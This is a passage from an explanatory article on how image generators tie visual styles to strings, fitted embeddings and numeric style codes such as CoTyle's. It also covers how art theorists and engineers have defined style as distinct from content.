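| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | none |
| 7.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | different colours, no new object |

At a weight of 7.5, this string acts as a style. A string twice as strong would reach 1.5 on both measures and also add its object to the image.

Guidance multiplies both numbers by the same factor, so the example produces a style effect only because it assumes a lower threshold for appearance than for objects. The real prediction in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 numbers, none reserved for colour or for objects, and each step changes the latent that the next step starts from.

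An experiment by Fraser gives the assumption some support. Fraser used a LoRA, a small set of added weights, to push Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards the face of Marilyn Monroe, and varied its strength while keeping the prompts and seeds the same. At a quarter of full strength, the pictures were generic portraits that had shifted towards a glamorous style. A resemblance began to appear at half strength, and the faces changed abruptly between half and three quarters. The style changed before the identity did, as the hypothesis predicts.

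However, the experiment produced only 15 pictures, and Fraser judged the order of the changes by eye. The signal also came from altered model weights rather than a string. In a separate set of 15 pictures, the identity stayed stable as the guidance weight rose from 5 to 11, but this is a poor test of the hypothesis because the LoRA's signal was strong and the lowest guidance weight was already well above 1. An experiment that starts with a weak string at a guidance weight of 1 would also need to run the same prompt without the string at every setting, because high guidance can make colours more saturated for any prompt.

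Struppek and colleagues show that shifting the conditioning can produce cultural changes in the image even when the prompt stays the same. They subtracted CLIP's vector for a Latin character from its vector for a Korean or Arabic one and added the difference to the vectors of an ordinary English prompt. The effect was much the same as putting the Korean or Arabic character in the prompt. Scaling the difference up from zero would test the weak-signal hypothesis by showing whether colours change before new objects appear.

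Weak or vague signals don't always produce styles. Daras and Dimakis' string for insects often produced other animals instead, so it reliably conveyed only a broad category of subject. That prompt contained no known noun, which suggests that a weak signal may produce a style only when it competes with one. Even then, a weak signal sometimes adds an object. When one noun made up only a tenth of Matsuhira and colleagues' mixtures, their detector still found its object for some of the pairs. They counted only objects, so it isn't known whether the colours changed in the others.

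### Padding tokens

When a prompt is short, most of the text encoder's token positions hold padding. These positions could in principle hold information about the picture's style while the prompt's own tokens hold the subject.

*Padding Tone* tested what padding contributes in six models by comparing two sets of pictures. For the first, the researchers kept the vectors for the prompt's own tokens and replaced those for the padding. For the second, they kept the original padding and replaced the vectors for the prompt's tokens. As in Kaplan and colleagues' pelican experiment, the replacement, or "clean", vectors came from a prompt made only of padding. If the original padding carries information, the second set should still resemble pictures from the full prompt.

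They used 500 prompts and ten seeds for each version. The table gives KID, which measures how far a set of pictures is from the set generated with the full prompt, so a lower score means a closer match. A frozen text encoder's weights stay fixed while the image generator trains.

| Model | Text encoder | Prompt tokens only | Padding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
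| Stable Diffusion 3 | frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX | frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | trained with the generator | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | trained with the generator | 7.37 | 0.48 |

With a frozen encoder, replacing the padding hardly changed the pictures, and SDXL also made no use of it. When the encoder had been trained on image generation, the padding carried a lot of information. In LLaMA-UNet, pictures generated from the padding alone were closer to the originals than pictures generated from the words of the prompt.

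FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 can also put information into the padding during denoising, because joint attention revises the text vectors. To detect this, the researchers repeated the replacement before every attention block at every step. In FLUX, pictures made from the padding alone had a CLIP similarity of 0.72 to the full-prompt pictures, compared with 0.46 for clean padding and 0.91 for the prompt's tokens. The researchers compare the padding in these two models to registers, places where a network stores information for later use. Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL can't use padding this way, since cross-attention leaves the text vectors unchanged.

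One example suggests a link between padding and style. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding in FLUX produced a cosy-looking picture that didn't match the rest of the prompt, and according to the researchers the cosiness came only from the padding. They propose that padding adds visual detail while the prompt's tokens carry most of the meaning. But they did not measure style separately, and CLIP similarity and KID also respond to content. Padding affected objects too. For "a boy visiting a zoo", FLUX without padding drew vague animal shapes and a cross between a giraffe and a horse.

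Padding is unlikely to explain the comic-book look of "broomix". Stable Diffusion 1.5 was not among the six models studied, but like Stable Diffusion 2 it combines a frozen CLIP encoder with cross-attention. Whether padding carries the style of an unfamiliar string in FLUX is unknown, because the study's prompts were ordinary descriptions. To test this, one could generate "a pelican, broomix" and replace only the padding, at every step, with the padding from a run of "a pelican". If "broomix" gives the pelican a distinctive look and the replacement removes it, the padding carries the style.

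## How can a look be tied to an invented word or a number on purpose?

"Broomix" got its comic-book look by accident, from whatever Stable Diffusion 1.5 had learned about the word's letters, and another model may have learned something else. Someone who wants a particular look can attach it to a word deliberately by fitting a new embedding to example pictures. Some systems also offer style codes, which are numbers that each stand for a look, so two people who type the same number get the same style.

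### Fitting a new word to a few pictures

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal et al., 2022) introduced the first method, textual inversion. The user supplies a handful of pictures that share a look and picks a name for it, such as "broomix". The software adds this name to the tokeniser's list as a single new token and gives it a starting embedding, typically copied from an existing word. Training then changes only this embedding, which has 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and leaves the model's weights fixed.

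Each step works like a step of the model's original training, but with one of the example pictures and a prompt such as "A painting in the style of broomix". The program compares the noise that the network predicts with the noise it added, then traces the error back through the image generator and the text encoder to find out how each of the 768 numbers contributed to it. It adjusts those numbers slightly to reduce the error and moves on to another picture and another noise pattern. In symbols, it searches for

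u* = argmin_u E ‖ξ − e(x_t, t, c(u))‖²

where u is the new embedding, c(u) is the conditioning that the text encoder produces when u stands in the new word's place, x_t is the noisy latent, ξ is the noise that the program added, and e is the network's prediction of it. E stands for the average over the example pictures, the noise patterns and the noise levels t.

This formula has no term for style. If all the examples show sailing boats, an embedding that means "sailing boat" also lowers the error, and the new word will put boats in every picture. The user can make this less likely by choosing examples with the same look but different subjects, since an embedding for boats doesn't lower the error on a picture of a kitchen.

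After the fitting, the letters of "broomix" are only a label. The tokeniser no longer splits the word into pieces, and a single vector now stands for it. In general, no string of characters would have produced that vector, because a tokeniser can only choose from the embeddings on its list.

### Where the fitted embeddings lie

In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) found that the fitted embedding for a vase can lie almost anywhere, even far from the embeddings of related words such as "jug" and "pot". They fitted 4,800 embeddings for 40 kinds of object, using eight pictures of each. A third of the embeddings were for Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the rest were for two models that recognise objects but don't draw them: OWL-v2, which locates objects in a picture, and a version of CLIP that classifies pictures.

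Each fitting started from an existing word, called the anchor, and had to stay close to it:

‖u − a‖ ≤ δ · D

Here a is the anchor's embedding and D is the distance from the anchor to the nearest other word. The team tried values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 for δ. When δ is 0.5 or less, no other word can be closer to the result than the anchor, because an embedding that has moved half of D away from "cat" is still at least half of D away from every other word.

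Performance levelled off at 0.5, so the fitted embedding could stay near its anchor. One embedding that was closer to "cat" than to any other word made Stable Diffusion draw a vase. Unrelated anchors worked as well as related ones. Trabucco and colleagues compare these embeddings to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input calculated to produce a very different output.

They then generated pictures from the text encoder's intermediate vectors, much as Toker and colleagues had done with ordinary words. They used an embedding that started at "strawberry" and was trained to produce a sombrero. The early layers gave strawberries, and the sombrero appeared only near the last of the 24 layers. With ordinary words, the first recognisable picture had already been close to the final one. The encoder therefore seems to process this pseudo-word as a strawberry through most of its layers.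 Plots of the encoder's summary token showed the same late change for ten objects, although such plots can distort distances because they reduce many dimensions to two.

The fitted embeddings also transferred poorly to other models. To move embeddings between two models, the team calculated a translation from more than 40,000 words that the models share. Ordinary words left out of this calculation worked nearly as well after translation as in their original model, and randomly chosen vectors close to a word also still worked. The fitted embeddings, however, lost much of their performance. Since the translation worked for ordinary words, the loss must come from the fitted embeddings themselves, which exploit details of one particular model.

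These results are about objects, and styles may behave differently. The test of generated pictures was also lenient, because CLIP only had to pick the right object from a collection of ten, so a vase with the wrong glaze would probably pass. A style depends on such details, and capturing them might require an embedding further from the anchor. The transfer tests moved embeddings between drawing, locating and classifying, but not to a second image generator. A pseudo-word fitted for one generator is unlikely to work in another with a different text encoder, so users will probably have to repeat the fitting.

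Textual inversion can also miss details because it trains only one vector. Trabucco and colleagues note that DreamBooth, a method that adjusts the model's weights along with the prompt, reproduces subjects better. However, DreamBooth users have to store and share the altered weights, which take up far more space than one vector.

### Midjourney's random styles

Textual inversion needs example pictures and access to the model's weights, which Midjourney keeps private. Midjourney's undated announcement *Random Style References* describes a simpler tool. Adding "--sref random" to a prompt gives the picture a random style, which the announcement illustrates with 121 runs of "a sailboat". Users who liked a result could get more pictures in that style by giving Midjourney the picture's URL.

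The announcement calls the tool a test of new algorithms for "exploring the latent space of visual styles" and says nothing else about how it works. Midjourney also has numeric style codes, which let users repeat a style without a reference picture. *A Style is Worth One Code* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) notes that the company has not published a technical report on them. A code might be a position in a stored list of style vectors or start a random process that creates a style on demand, and a user could not tell which.

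### How CoTyle turns a number into a style

Liu and colleagues built CoTyle as an open counterpart to Midjourney's codes. They released it in November 2025 and published the work at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026. The system has three trained parts.

The first is a codebook, a list of 1,024 learned vectors. A vision network turns a reference picture into 196 vectors, and the program replaces each with an entry from the codebook. The picture's style is then a list of 196 index numbers. This rounding discards a lot of information, and the training is meant to make it discard the content and keep the style.

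For this the team used pairs of pictures, some with the same style and some with different styles. If s is the cosine similarity of the two pictures' vectors, with the first picture's vectors passed through the codebook, the penalty for a pair is

(1 − s)² if the styles are the same

max(0, s − m)² if the styles are different

where m is a margin below which different styles count as far enough apart. Suppose m is 0.2, an invented value. A pair with a similarity of 0.7 then costs 0.09 if the styles match and 0.25 if they don't. A pair of different styles with a similarity of 0.1 costs nothing.

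According to the supplement to *A Style is Worth One Code*, the training data consists of 400,000 pairs of pictures that the team generated and 20,000 pairs from a paid source. The two pictures in a pair share a style but show different things, so recording the subject in the codebook can't lower the penalty.

A second penalty is supposed to keep the codebook's output close to the original picture vectors. The formula in the paper penalises similarity, which would do the opposite, but this is presumably a misprint. Both penalties mattered when the team tested taking style from reference pictures. The team compared the outputs with the references by CSD score, which measures how similar two pictures' styles are using a learned style embedding. The average score was 0.579 with both penalties, 0.489 without the pairs of different styles, and 0.410 without the second penalty.

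The second part of CoTyle is an image generator adapted from Qwen-Image. Its text encoder is a vision-language model, which accepts picture vectors as well as words, and CoTyle supplies the 196 codebook vectors as the picture input. During training, the generator received the style of one picture and the caption of its partner and had to produce the partner, so copying objects from the first picture wouldn't have helped.

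These two parts let CoTyle imitate the style of a reference picture. The third part, a small language model, removes the need for a reference. The team trained it from scratch on lists of index numbers, as one would train a text model on sentences. It learned which indices tend to follow which, so it can generate new lists that resemble those of real styles.

When a user types a style code, the program uses it to seed a random number generator, which determines the first index. The language model supplies the other 195. The program looks up the corresponding vectors in the codebook and passes them to the image generator with the prompt. The public demo, Kwai-Kolors' *CoTyle*, has a separate seed for the noise, so a user can keep the style and generate a different image from the same prompt.

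The number doesn't describe a style. The styles for codes 4081 and 4082 are no more alike than those for any other two codes, and users have to try numbers until they find a style they like, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. There is also no simple way to calculate the number that matches an existing painting.

For the same reason, a CoTyle code works with only one version of the model. If the developers retrained the language model, 4081 would produce a different list of indices. Even the same list would produce a different look with another image generator. The demo's developers mention a stronger private version based on Kolors, their own image model, so a code from the public version can't be expected to give the same style there. Midjourney's codes very likely depend on the model version too, since any short code needs a particular model to interpret it.

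### Codes that describe almost nothing

Liu and colleagues noticed that roughly 5–10% of the codebook's indices turned up far more often than the rest. When they built styles from these indices alone, the pictures looked almost the same as those generated without any style input. They concluded that the frequent indices act as meaningless placeholders. According to the supplement, replacing these indices with random ones made little difference.

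These styles are the counterpart of prompts that give default images. According to the supplement, pictures made only from frequent indices keep "strong stylistic coherence". This is confusing, but it fits the rest of the evidence if the coherent style is the generator's default.

Without a correction, many codes gave photorealistic pictures. CoTyle therefore multiplies the language model's score for each frequent index by

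e^(−k(f − τ))

where f is the index's frequency, τ is the threshold above which the correction applies, and k sets its strength. This makes a frequent index less likely only if its score is positive, because shrinking a negative score moves it up towards zero. In practice the correction helped. The average CSD score of pictures with the same code rose from 0.530 to 0.601, and diversity across codes (1 minus the CSD score of pictures with different codes) rose from 0.749 to 0.776.

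### How many styles can a code reach?

Each index has 1,024 possible values, or 10 bits, so a list of 196 indices has 1,960 bits, enough for about 10^590 different lists. The user's number has a much smaller range. Two sliders in the demo, presumably for the style code and the seed, run from 1 to 4,294,967,295, the range of a 32-bit number, so the demo can reach at most about 4.3 billion lists.

An encoder can also calculate a code from a picture. One open design for Stable Diffusion 1.5 compresses a picture into 20 numbers and writes each as one of the 64 symbols of base64, a standard way of storing data as text. Each symbol holds 6 bits, so the 20 symbols hold 120 bits. An extra digit gives the encoder's version, because a code needs the matching decoder.

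| What identifies the look | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-word in Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 768 numbers of 16 bits | 12,288 |
| CoTyle's list of indices | 196 indices of 10 bits | 1,960 |
| Base64 code | 20 symbols of 6 bits | 120 |
| CoTyle's style code in the demo | one 32-bit number | 32 |

These are upper limits on the number of distinct labels, and many labels may give styles that nobody could tell apart. The pseudo-word's figure also assumes that the software stores each number in 16 bits. A 1,960-bit list would take 327 base64 symbols, which is too long to remember but easy to paste. CoTyle can produce such a list from any picture, so its users could share the style of an existing painting by sending its list.

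CoTyle may be able to produce far fewer than 4.3 billion styles from style codes, depending on how its language model chooses the indices after the first. The model could draw each one at random according to its predicted probabilities, with the user's number fixing all the draws, or it could always take the most probable index. With the second method, called greedy choice, the first index would determine all the others, so CoTyle would have at most 1,024 styles.

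The paper mentions random sampling only for the first index and says that the model then generates the rest "autoregressively", meaning one after another. The later indices could therefore be sampled at random or chosen greedily. Liu and colleagues call their correction for frequent indices a sampling strategy, which suggests that the later indices are random too, but such a correction would also change the results of greedy choice.

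The published scores can't settle this. Liu and colleagues tested 500 random codes. If there were only 1,024 equally likely styles, those codes would cover about 396 of them, and roughly a fifth of the codes would repeat an earlier style. These repeats would barely lower the diversity score, because it averages over pairs of codes and only one pair in 1,024 would match. Running the released software on several thousand codes and counting the different lists would test this directly.

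The size of the codebook is also slightly uncertain. The paper gives it as 1,024 entries, but the axis on the supplement's plot of index frequencies runs to 8,000. The plot may show a different version of the codebook. With about 8,000 entries, greedy choice would allow about 8,000 styles.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the order of the indices doesn't affect the style. If they are right, many of the 10^590 lists are duplicates, and the capacity falls to about 770 bits. Their evidence comes from blending two styles by taking some indices from each. The result looked much the same whether they took the first half from one style and the second half from the other, or picked positions at random. But each index apparently stayed in its original position, so the experiment doesn't show whether shuffling the list would change the style.

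### CoTyle compared with Midjourney

For the main comparison, Liu and colleagues generated four pictures for each of their 500 codes and collected 500 pictures by hand from Midjourney's website. They measured consistency as the average CSD score of pictures with the same code.

| System | Consistency | Diversity | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTyle | 0.601 | 0.776 | 0.312 |
| Midjourney | 0.473 | 0.809 | 0.309 |

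CoTyle's styles were more consistent, and Midjourney's were slightly more varied. Neither score means much alone, but together they give the effect of a code, calculated in the same way as the effect of a string. For CoTyle, pictures with different codes had a similarity of 1 − 0.776 = 0.224, and sharing a code added 0.377. For Midjourney, sharing a code added 0.473 − 0.191 = 0.282. By this measure, codes have a clear effect in both systems, and a larger one in CoTyle.

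The size of CoTyle's lead is doubtful, however. The Midjourney sample is small, covering only 125 codes if it also has four pictures per code. The prompts for the website pictures may also have been more varied or have included other styles, and either could lower Midjourney's consistency. CoTyle had a further advantage because the team used the CSD score both to remove low-scoring training pairs and to evaluate the results.

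A small user study avoids that last problem. In it, 35 volunteers rated 144 samples on a three-point scale and found CoTyle's styles more consistent and better looking but slightly less diverse. These ratings agree with the CSD scores, but they don't remove the doubts about how the Midjourney pictures were chosen.

Liu and colleagues suggest that CoTyle's styles are less diverse because its training set is too narrow. This is plausible, because 32 bits give about 4.3 billion codes, thousands for each of the roughly 420,000 styles in the training pairs. They also describe CoTyle's styles as novel, but none of these scores measures how much the styles differ from those in the training pictures. A generator that mostly reproduced familiar styles could still score well on consistency and diversity.

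When CoTyle takes its style from a reference picture, its CSD score is 0.579, barely above the 0.575 of InstantStyle, an earlier method. FLUX Kontext, a general editing model, scored 0.422. These scores compare an output with a reference, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.601 for pictures that share a code.

### Sending style through the text encoder

CoTyle passes its style vectors through the text encoder. Liu and colleagues also built a version that places them next to the noisy latent in the image generator.

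| Where the style enters | Similarity to the reference's style | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Text side | 0.579 | 0.323 |
| Image side | 0.531 | 0.326 |

The text route followed the reference's style more closely but matched the prompt very slightly less well. In one example, with a red paper-cut as the reference, the image route reproduced the red but missed the circular outlines, which the text route picked up. The team's explanation is that people recognise a style by more than its colours, and that a vision-language model represents those other features better.

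This makes the text encoder useful for style even though the user types only a number, but it also makes the result harder to interpret. Circular outlines could be part of a paper-cut style, or they could be shapes that happened to be in the reference. A method that transfers more of them will seem better or worse depending on which explanation the person judging it believes.

### How codes differ from nonsense strings

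A user might type "4081" or "broomix" after a prompt and get a consistent look from either, but systems can produce such looks in very different ways.

| What the user types | How the system reads it | Where the look comes from | What happens if one character changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense string | as ordinary text, in pieces | associations that the model picked up in training | the pieces may change, and the picture with them |
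| Pseudo-word | as one token with a fitted embedding | the user's example pictures | the label no longer works |
| CoTyle's style code | as the seed for a list of indices | styles in the training pairs | an unrelated style appears |
| Base64 code | as 20 numbers for a decoder | the picture that someone encoded | one of the 20 numbers changes |

The digits of a style code don't go through CoTyle's text encoder. If someone typed 4081 into the prompt instead, the tokeniser would treat it as text, and the image might show the number painted on a wall. Generating "a pelican" with style code 4081, and then "a pelican, 4081" without a style code, would show how different these two uses of the number are.

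The success of style codes is therefore almost no evidence of whether ordinary text-to-image models treat arbitrary strings as styles. Liu and colleagues trained CoTyle on hundreds of thousands of pairs to keep a look constant while the subject changed. Nobody trained Stable Diffusion to do this for "broomix", and if the word's comic-book look carried over to a pelican, that would be a by-product of learning from captions. Textual inversion is an intermediate case, because the user chooses the examples but the fitting has no separate penalty for copying their subjects.

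## What counts as style, and what counts as content?

Two people could agree on how CoTyle's red paper-cut looks and still disagree about whether its circular outlines are part of its style. The working definition of style doesn't settle this, because they would first have to decide whether the subject of a paper-cut is, for example, a bird or a bird inside a circle.

Art historians and philosophers have proposed several ways to distinguish style from content, and engineers have had to write theirs as formulas. Four kinds of picture help to compare these distinctions. A Cubist guitar, as Picasso and Braque painted it, consists of flat, overlapping planes that show the instrument from several sides. A Baroque portrait has a brightly lit face, and perhaps a lace collar, against a dark background. A paper-cut figure is a flat silhouette with holes for its details. A character from a Franco-Belgian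 comic, such as Asterix, has an oversized nose, a black outline and flat colours. Each has a feature that could count as style or content: the guitar's broken-up shape, the collar, the silhouette and the nose.

### Form that stays constant

In his 1953 essay "Style", the art historian Meyer Schapiro defines style as the constant form, and sometimes the constant elements, qualities and expression, in the art of a person or group. *Vasari, Schapiro, Schaafsma* (2019), an article on style in rock art, explains that Schapiro allows technique, material and subject matter into the definition but gives priority to the relationships between forms. These relationships give a work its qualities, and through them its expression. Schapiro calls style a "system of forms with a quality and a meaningful expression" (quoted in caa.reviews).

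A paper-cut and a comic can share elements, such as flat red shapes, but these relate differently in each because a paper-cut has to hold together as one sheet, while a comic artist separates areas of colour with outlines. The planes of the Cubist guitar and the contrast between the lit face and its background are also relationships, so Schapiro's definition covers much of a picture's layout. It also covers the comic character's proportions if the artist draws other characters the same way.

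Schapiro's definition is less helpful for subjects that recur. Picasso and Braque painted guitars so often that the guitar is fairly constant in their Cubist work. Schapiro can count it as part of their style, but then a pelican painted in the same manner would lack part of that style. Whether a feature is constant also depends on which pictures one compares, which the definition doesn't specify.

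Schapiro accepts that one work may contain several styles. Franco-Belgian comics, for example, often put a simply drawn character in front of a detailed, realistic background. He also thinks that people grasp style directly, and that qualitative language describes it more precisely than numbers do. If he is right about language, any formula for style will leave something out.

*Vasari, Schapiro, Schaafsma* adds that every depiction has a style and that European realism is one style among others. Many people would call the Baroque portrait simply lifelike, as though it had no style. It is easy to make the same mistake with an image generator, because its photorealistic pictures may look like images before any style is added.

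### Goodman's objection to "what" and "how"

Goodman (1975), in *The Status of Style*, rejects the common formula that content is what a work says and style is how the work says it. Buildings, abstract paintings and most music have no subject, so their style can't be a way of saying something about one. In other cases, a difference in subject is itself a difference in style. Goodman imagines one historian who writes about a period in terms of military conflicts and another who writes about it in terms of social changes. He argues that their styles differ because of what they say, not because of their prose.

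Goodman argues that subject matter can be part of style, even if style is a way of saying things, because choosing a subject can be a way of treating a larger one. Writing about Renaissance battles rather than Renaissance arts, for example, is a way of writing about the Renaissance. He also describes the different subjects of Vermeer, de Heem and two of their contemporaries as different ways of depicting life in seventeenth-century Holland. By the same reasoning, guitars and bottles could be the Cubists' way of depicting Paris, which would make the guitar part of their style.

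Goodman still distinguishes style from subject. The military-minded historian can write about another period and keep his style, although nearly everything he says is new. Style and subject are distinct if they can vary separately, even if no one can say exactly the same thing in two ways. The test of keeping "broomix" and changing the noun requires only that they vary separately, but a program can restyle a photograph without changing its content only if exactly the same content can be presented in two ways.

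Under his own definition, a stylistic feature must be characteristic of an author, period, place or school, and it must belong to the way the work functions as a symbol. A work can function as a symbol by saying something, expressing something such as gloom, or exemplifying a property, which means being a sample of it. A tailor's swatch exemplifies its colour and weave but not its size or shape, although it has those too.

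The second condition excludes a lot of evidence that identifies a work's origin. A signature or the chemistry of the pigments may show who painted a portrait, but neither is a feature of its style. Goodman also imagines a novelist who begins the second word of an unusual proportion of sentences with a consonant. A count could identify the author, but the novels, as novels, aren't samples of that property. Image models leave mostly invisible traces from which a classifier can identify a picture's seed, and by Goodman's definition those traces are not style either.

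The definition divides the comic character's features more finely than a split between "what" and "how" would. A large nose is stylistic if the artist gives one to nearly everybody, while a waistcoat that only this character wears is probably part of the character. In the Baroque portrait, the lighting and the dignity it expresses can be stylistic, but the sitter's identity usually isn't. The paper-cut exemplifies sharp edges and flatness, as a fabric swatch exemplifies its weave.

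It is often hard to say what a picture exemplifies, though. It might exemplify its circular outlines, or it might merely have them, as the swatch has its shape. Goodman concedes the difficulty but says it implies that there is something to determine. That doesn't follow, because a question can also be hard to answer when the facts don't settle it.

He also writes that a quality common to a random selection of works is of little interest, partly because nobody can test the observation on further cases. But anyone with the right model can test a nonsense string like "broomix", or style code 4081, by generating more pictures from it. If the new pictures have the same look, the string or code works somewhat like an artist's name, even though there is no artist.

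### One artist's style and a historian's category

The philosopher Richard Wollheim distinguishes the individual style of an artist from general style, which the encyclopedia article *Art, Style and Genre in* divides into universal, period and school style. According to *style and personality* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wollheim regards general styles as categories that historians invent to organise their knowledge. He thinks an individual style is psychologically real, because it consists of the features that depend on processes characteristic of the artist's work.

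On Wollheim's account, "Cubist" and "Baroque" are convenient groupings, so Cubism has no true boundary to find, but it still makes sense to ask what belongs to Picasso's style. Picasso and Braque painted some guitars that many viewers can't tell apart, yet the styles of those paintings could still differ, because each painter had his own way of arriving at the picture.

This gives a principled answer for a painter such as Rembrandt, but a much less principled one in other cases. A paper-cut may follow a pattern that people have copied for generations, and several artists may draw the same comic character. The comic look of "broomix" has no individual artist behind it, so it could at most be a general style. A generator may also reproduce every visible feature of a painter's work without any of the processes that produced them. Under Schapiro's definition, its output would match the painter's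 style, but under Wollheim's it would only imitate the results of that style.

Jason Gaiger objected in 2002 that general styles are more than labels of convenience. He argued that one can compare how pictures organise form, whatever their period or subject, and that the comparison has explanatory force. His parameters for the comparison come from Heinrich Wölfflin, an art historian who described the change from Renaissance to Baroque art with five pairs of opposites. *Painterly and Planar* notes that Gaiger's reconstruction drops the last two pairs because the first three imply them.

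The first pair is linear and painterly, and the second is plane and recession. In a linear picture, clear outlines separate the forms, while in a painterly one the forms merge through light and shade. Plane means that things lie in layers parallel to the surface, and recession means that the composition leads into depth. A typical Baroque portrait is painterly and recedes, and a paper-cut is about as linear and planar as a picture can be. People can check these features without knowing who made the picture, which supports Gaiger. The pairs were not designed for a picture like the Cubist guitar, which is harder to classify because its hard edges dissolve into neighbouring planes and its depth is shallow and contradictory.

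In *Artistic Style as the Expression of Ideals*, Hopkins and Riggle (2021) connect individual style with the artist's ideals rather than the artist's processes. On this view, if Picasso and Braque had the same ideals when painting guitars, the paintings might count as one style.

### Style as the rows of a table

Joshua Tenenbaum and William Freeman gave a mathematical definition in *Separating Style and Content with Bilinear Models* (2000). They treat examples as the cells of a table with a row for every style and a column for every content. The rows could be fonts and the columns letters. In one version of the model, a cell is

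y = A_s b_c

where y is a list of numbers that describes the example, b_c is a vector for content c, and A_s is a matrix for style s. The vector for a letter stays the same in every font, and the matrix for a font stays the same for every letter. A program fits both to the examples it has and can then fill in missing cells.

With one number in each place, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the numbers below (which are invented) measure how dark a picture is.

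| | Pelican | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Paper-cut | 6 | 8 |
| Comic | 3 | ? |

For the pelican, the paper-cut is twice as dark as the comic. The model assumes that the same factor applies to the kitchen, so it predicts 4.

The second version of the model gives both style and content a vector:

y_k = Σ_i Σ_j w_ijk a_i b_j

Here a describes the style, b describes the content, and the weights w determine how they combine into the k-th number. If one swaps a and b and reorders the weights to match, the formula stays the same, so it doesn't determine which factor is the style. The person who set up the table chose to treat fonts as the style and letters as the content.

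The model works fairly well for the lighting of a Baroque portrait because light adds up. Apart from the camera's adjustments, a photograph of a face under two lamps is the sum of the photographs under each lamp. But the faces have to line up so that each number refers to the same part of the face in every picture. The model works badly for the Cubist guitar because a painter cuts up a guitar and a human head in different places, so no single matrix turns ordinary pictures of both into Cubist ones.

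How well a linear model describes the comic nose depends on what y lists. If y lists pixel values, enlarging a nose moves its edges to other pixels, and multiplying by a fixed matrix describes this poorly for faces in different positions. If y lists the coordinates of the eyes, nose and mouth, the same enlargement is easy to calculate. A paper-cut poses a similar problem, because reducing a photograph to paper and holes requires yes-or-no decisions that a linear model can't represent.

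### Style as texture

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge proposed a different definition in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015), which needs no table and works from a single painting. Their program repaints a photograph in the manner of the painting. It passes both through a network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects. Each layer of the network contains many features, and each feature responds more strongly in some parts of the picture than in others. Let F_ip be the response of feature i at position p. The Gram matrix is

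G_ij = Σ_p F_ip F_jp

so each entry says how strongly two features respond at the same positions, added up over the whole picture.

Take a layer with two features, one for outlines and one for red, and a picture with four positions.

| Feature | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The entries are

outline with outline: 2² + 0² + 1² + 0² = 5

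red with red: 1² + 3² + 0² + 0² = 10

outline with red: 2·1 + 0·3 + 1·0 + 0·0 = 2

Now shuffle the positions, moving both responses at each position together.

| Feature | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Red | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The sums are 1 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 5, then 0 + 1 + 0 + 9 = 10, and 0 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 2. The matrix is the same as before, because shuffling only changes the order of the products in each sum. The Gram matrix records that outlines and red sometimes occur together, but not where, which is roughly what people mean by texture.

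Each position in a real network responds to a patch of the picture, and the patches get larger in deeper layers. The matrix therefore keeps information about small arrangements within a patch, such as two crossing brushstrokes, but loses the arrangement of the patches. Shuffling the picture's pixels would break up the small arrangements and change the matrix.

To transfer a style, the program adjusts the pixels of a new picture step by step to reduce a weighted sum of two errors, one for content and one for style. The user sets the weights. *Style Transfer*, a survey by Zhang and Tang (2025), defines the content error as the difference between the new picture's responses and the photograph's in deep layers, and the style error as the difference between the new picture's Gram matrices and the painting's, mainly in shallower layers.

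The choice of layers matters because the program calculates the Gram matrix from the responses. If two pictures have identical responses in a layer, they also have identical Gram matrices there. Within one layer, then, style is a summary of content with the positions removed, not something separate from it.

Applying the Gram matrices of a Cubist guitar to a photograph of a pelican would probably fill the bird with brown and grey facets but leave its outline intact, because the content error penalises changes to the shapes a Cubist would have broken up. The Baroque portrait would contribute its colours and brushwork, but not its way of lighting the head and leaving the rest dark. The paper-cut would contribute flat red areas and hard edges, but not a silhouette that holds together as one sheet. The comic character's nose would have almost no effect, since its size relative to the face is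 a matter of layout.

Adaptive instance normalisation, a later and faster method, keeps even less information than the Gram matrix. It records only the mean and standard deviation of each feature. With 512 features, it stores 1,024 numbers per layer, compared with 262,144 in the Gram matrix. Suppose the red responses in the first table are rearranged to 0, 3, 0 and 1, while the other responses stay where they are. Red and outlines then never occur in the same place, so their entry in the Gram matrix drops from 2 to 0. The mean and standard deviation of each feature stay the same, so the later method would treat the pictures before and after the change as having the same style. Zhang and Tang say that replacing the Gram matrix with these statistics remains perceptually faithful. If so, much of the detail in the Gram matrix has little effect on what people notice in stylised pictures.

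### Style as whatever a label's pictures share

More recent systems mostly learn style from labeled examples instead of defining it with a formula. Their developers collect pictures with the same style label and train a network to give them similar embeddings. CoTyle trains on pairs this way, and the embedding behind the CSD score also relies on style labels. Style is then any property that helps the network group pictures that share a label.

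This can include the structure that a Gram matrix loses. A network can learn that Cubist pictures break up their subjects, that Baroque painters concentrate the light on faces, and that the characters in one group of comics all have large noses. It can equally well learn that pictures labeled Cubist often contain guitars. If most of the Baroque portraits show lace collars, a collar becomes evidence of the style, just as the lighting does. Goodman might accept some of these subjects as stylistic, but he would not accept a museum's watermark, which would also help the network identify the style.

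CoTyle's training pairs reduce the problem because the two pictures in each pair share a style but not a subject. But the team generated most of these pairs, so "the same style" means whatever the generator kept constant across the two subjects. If the generator gave every paper-cut a circular outline, CoTyle would learn the circle as part of paper-cut style, even if real paper-cuts come in many shapes.

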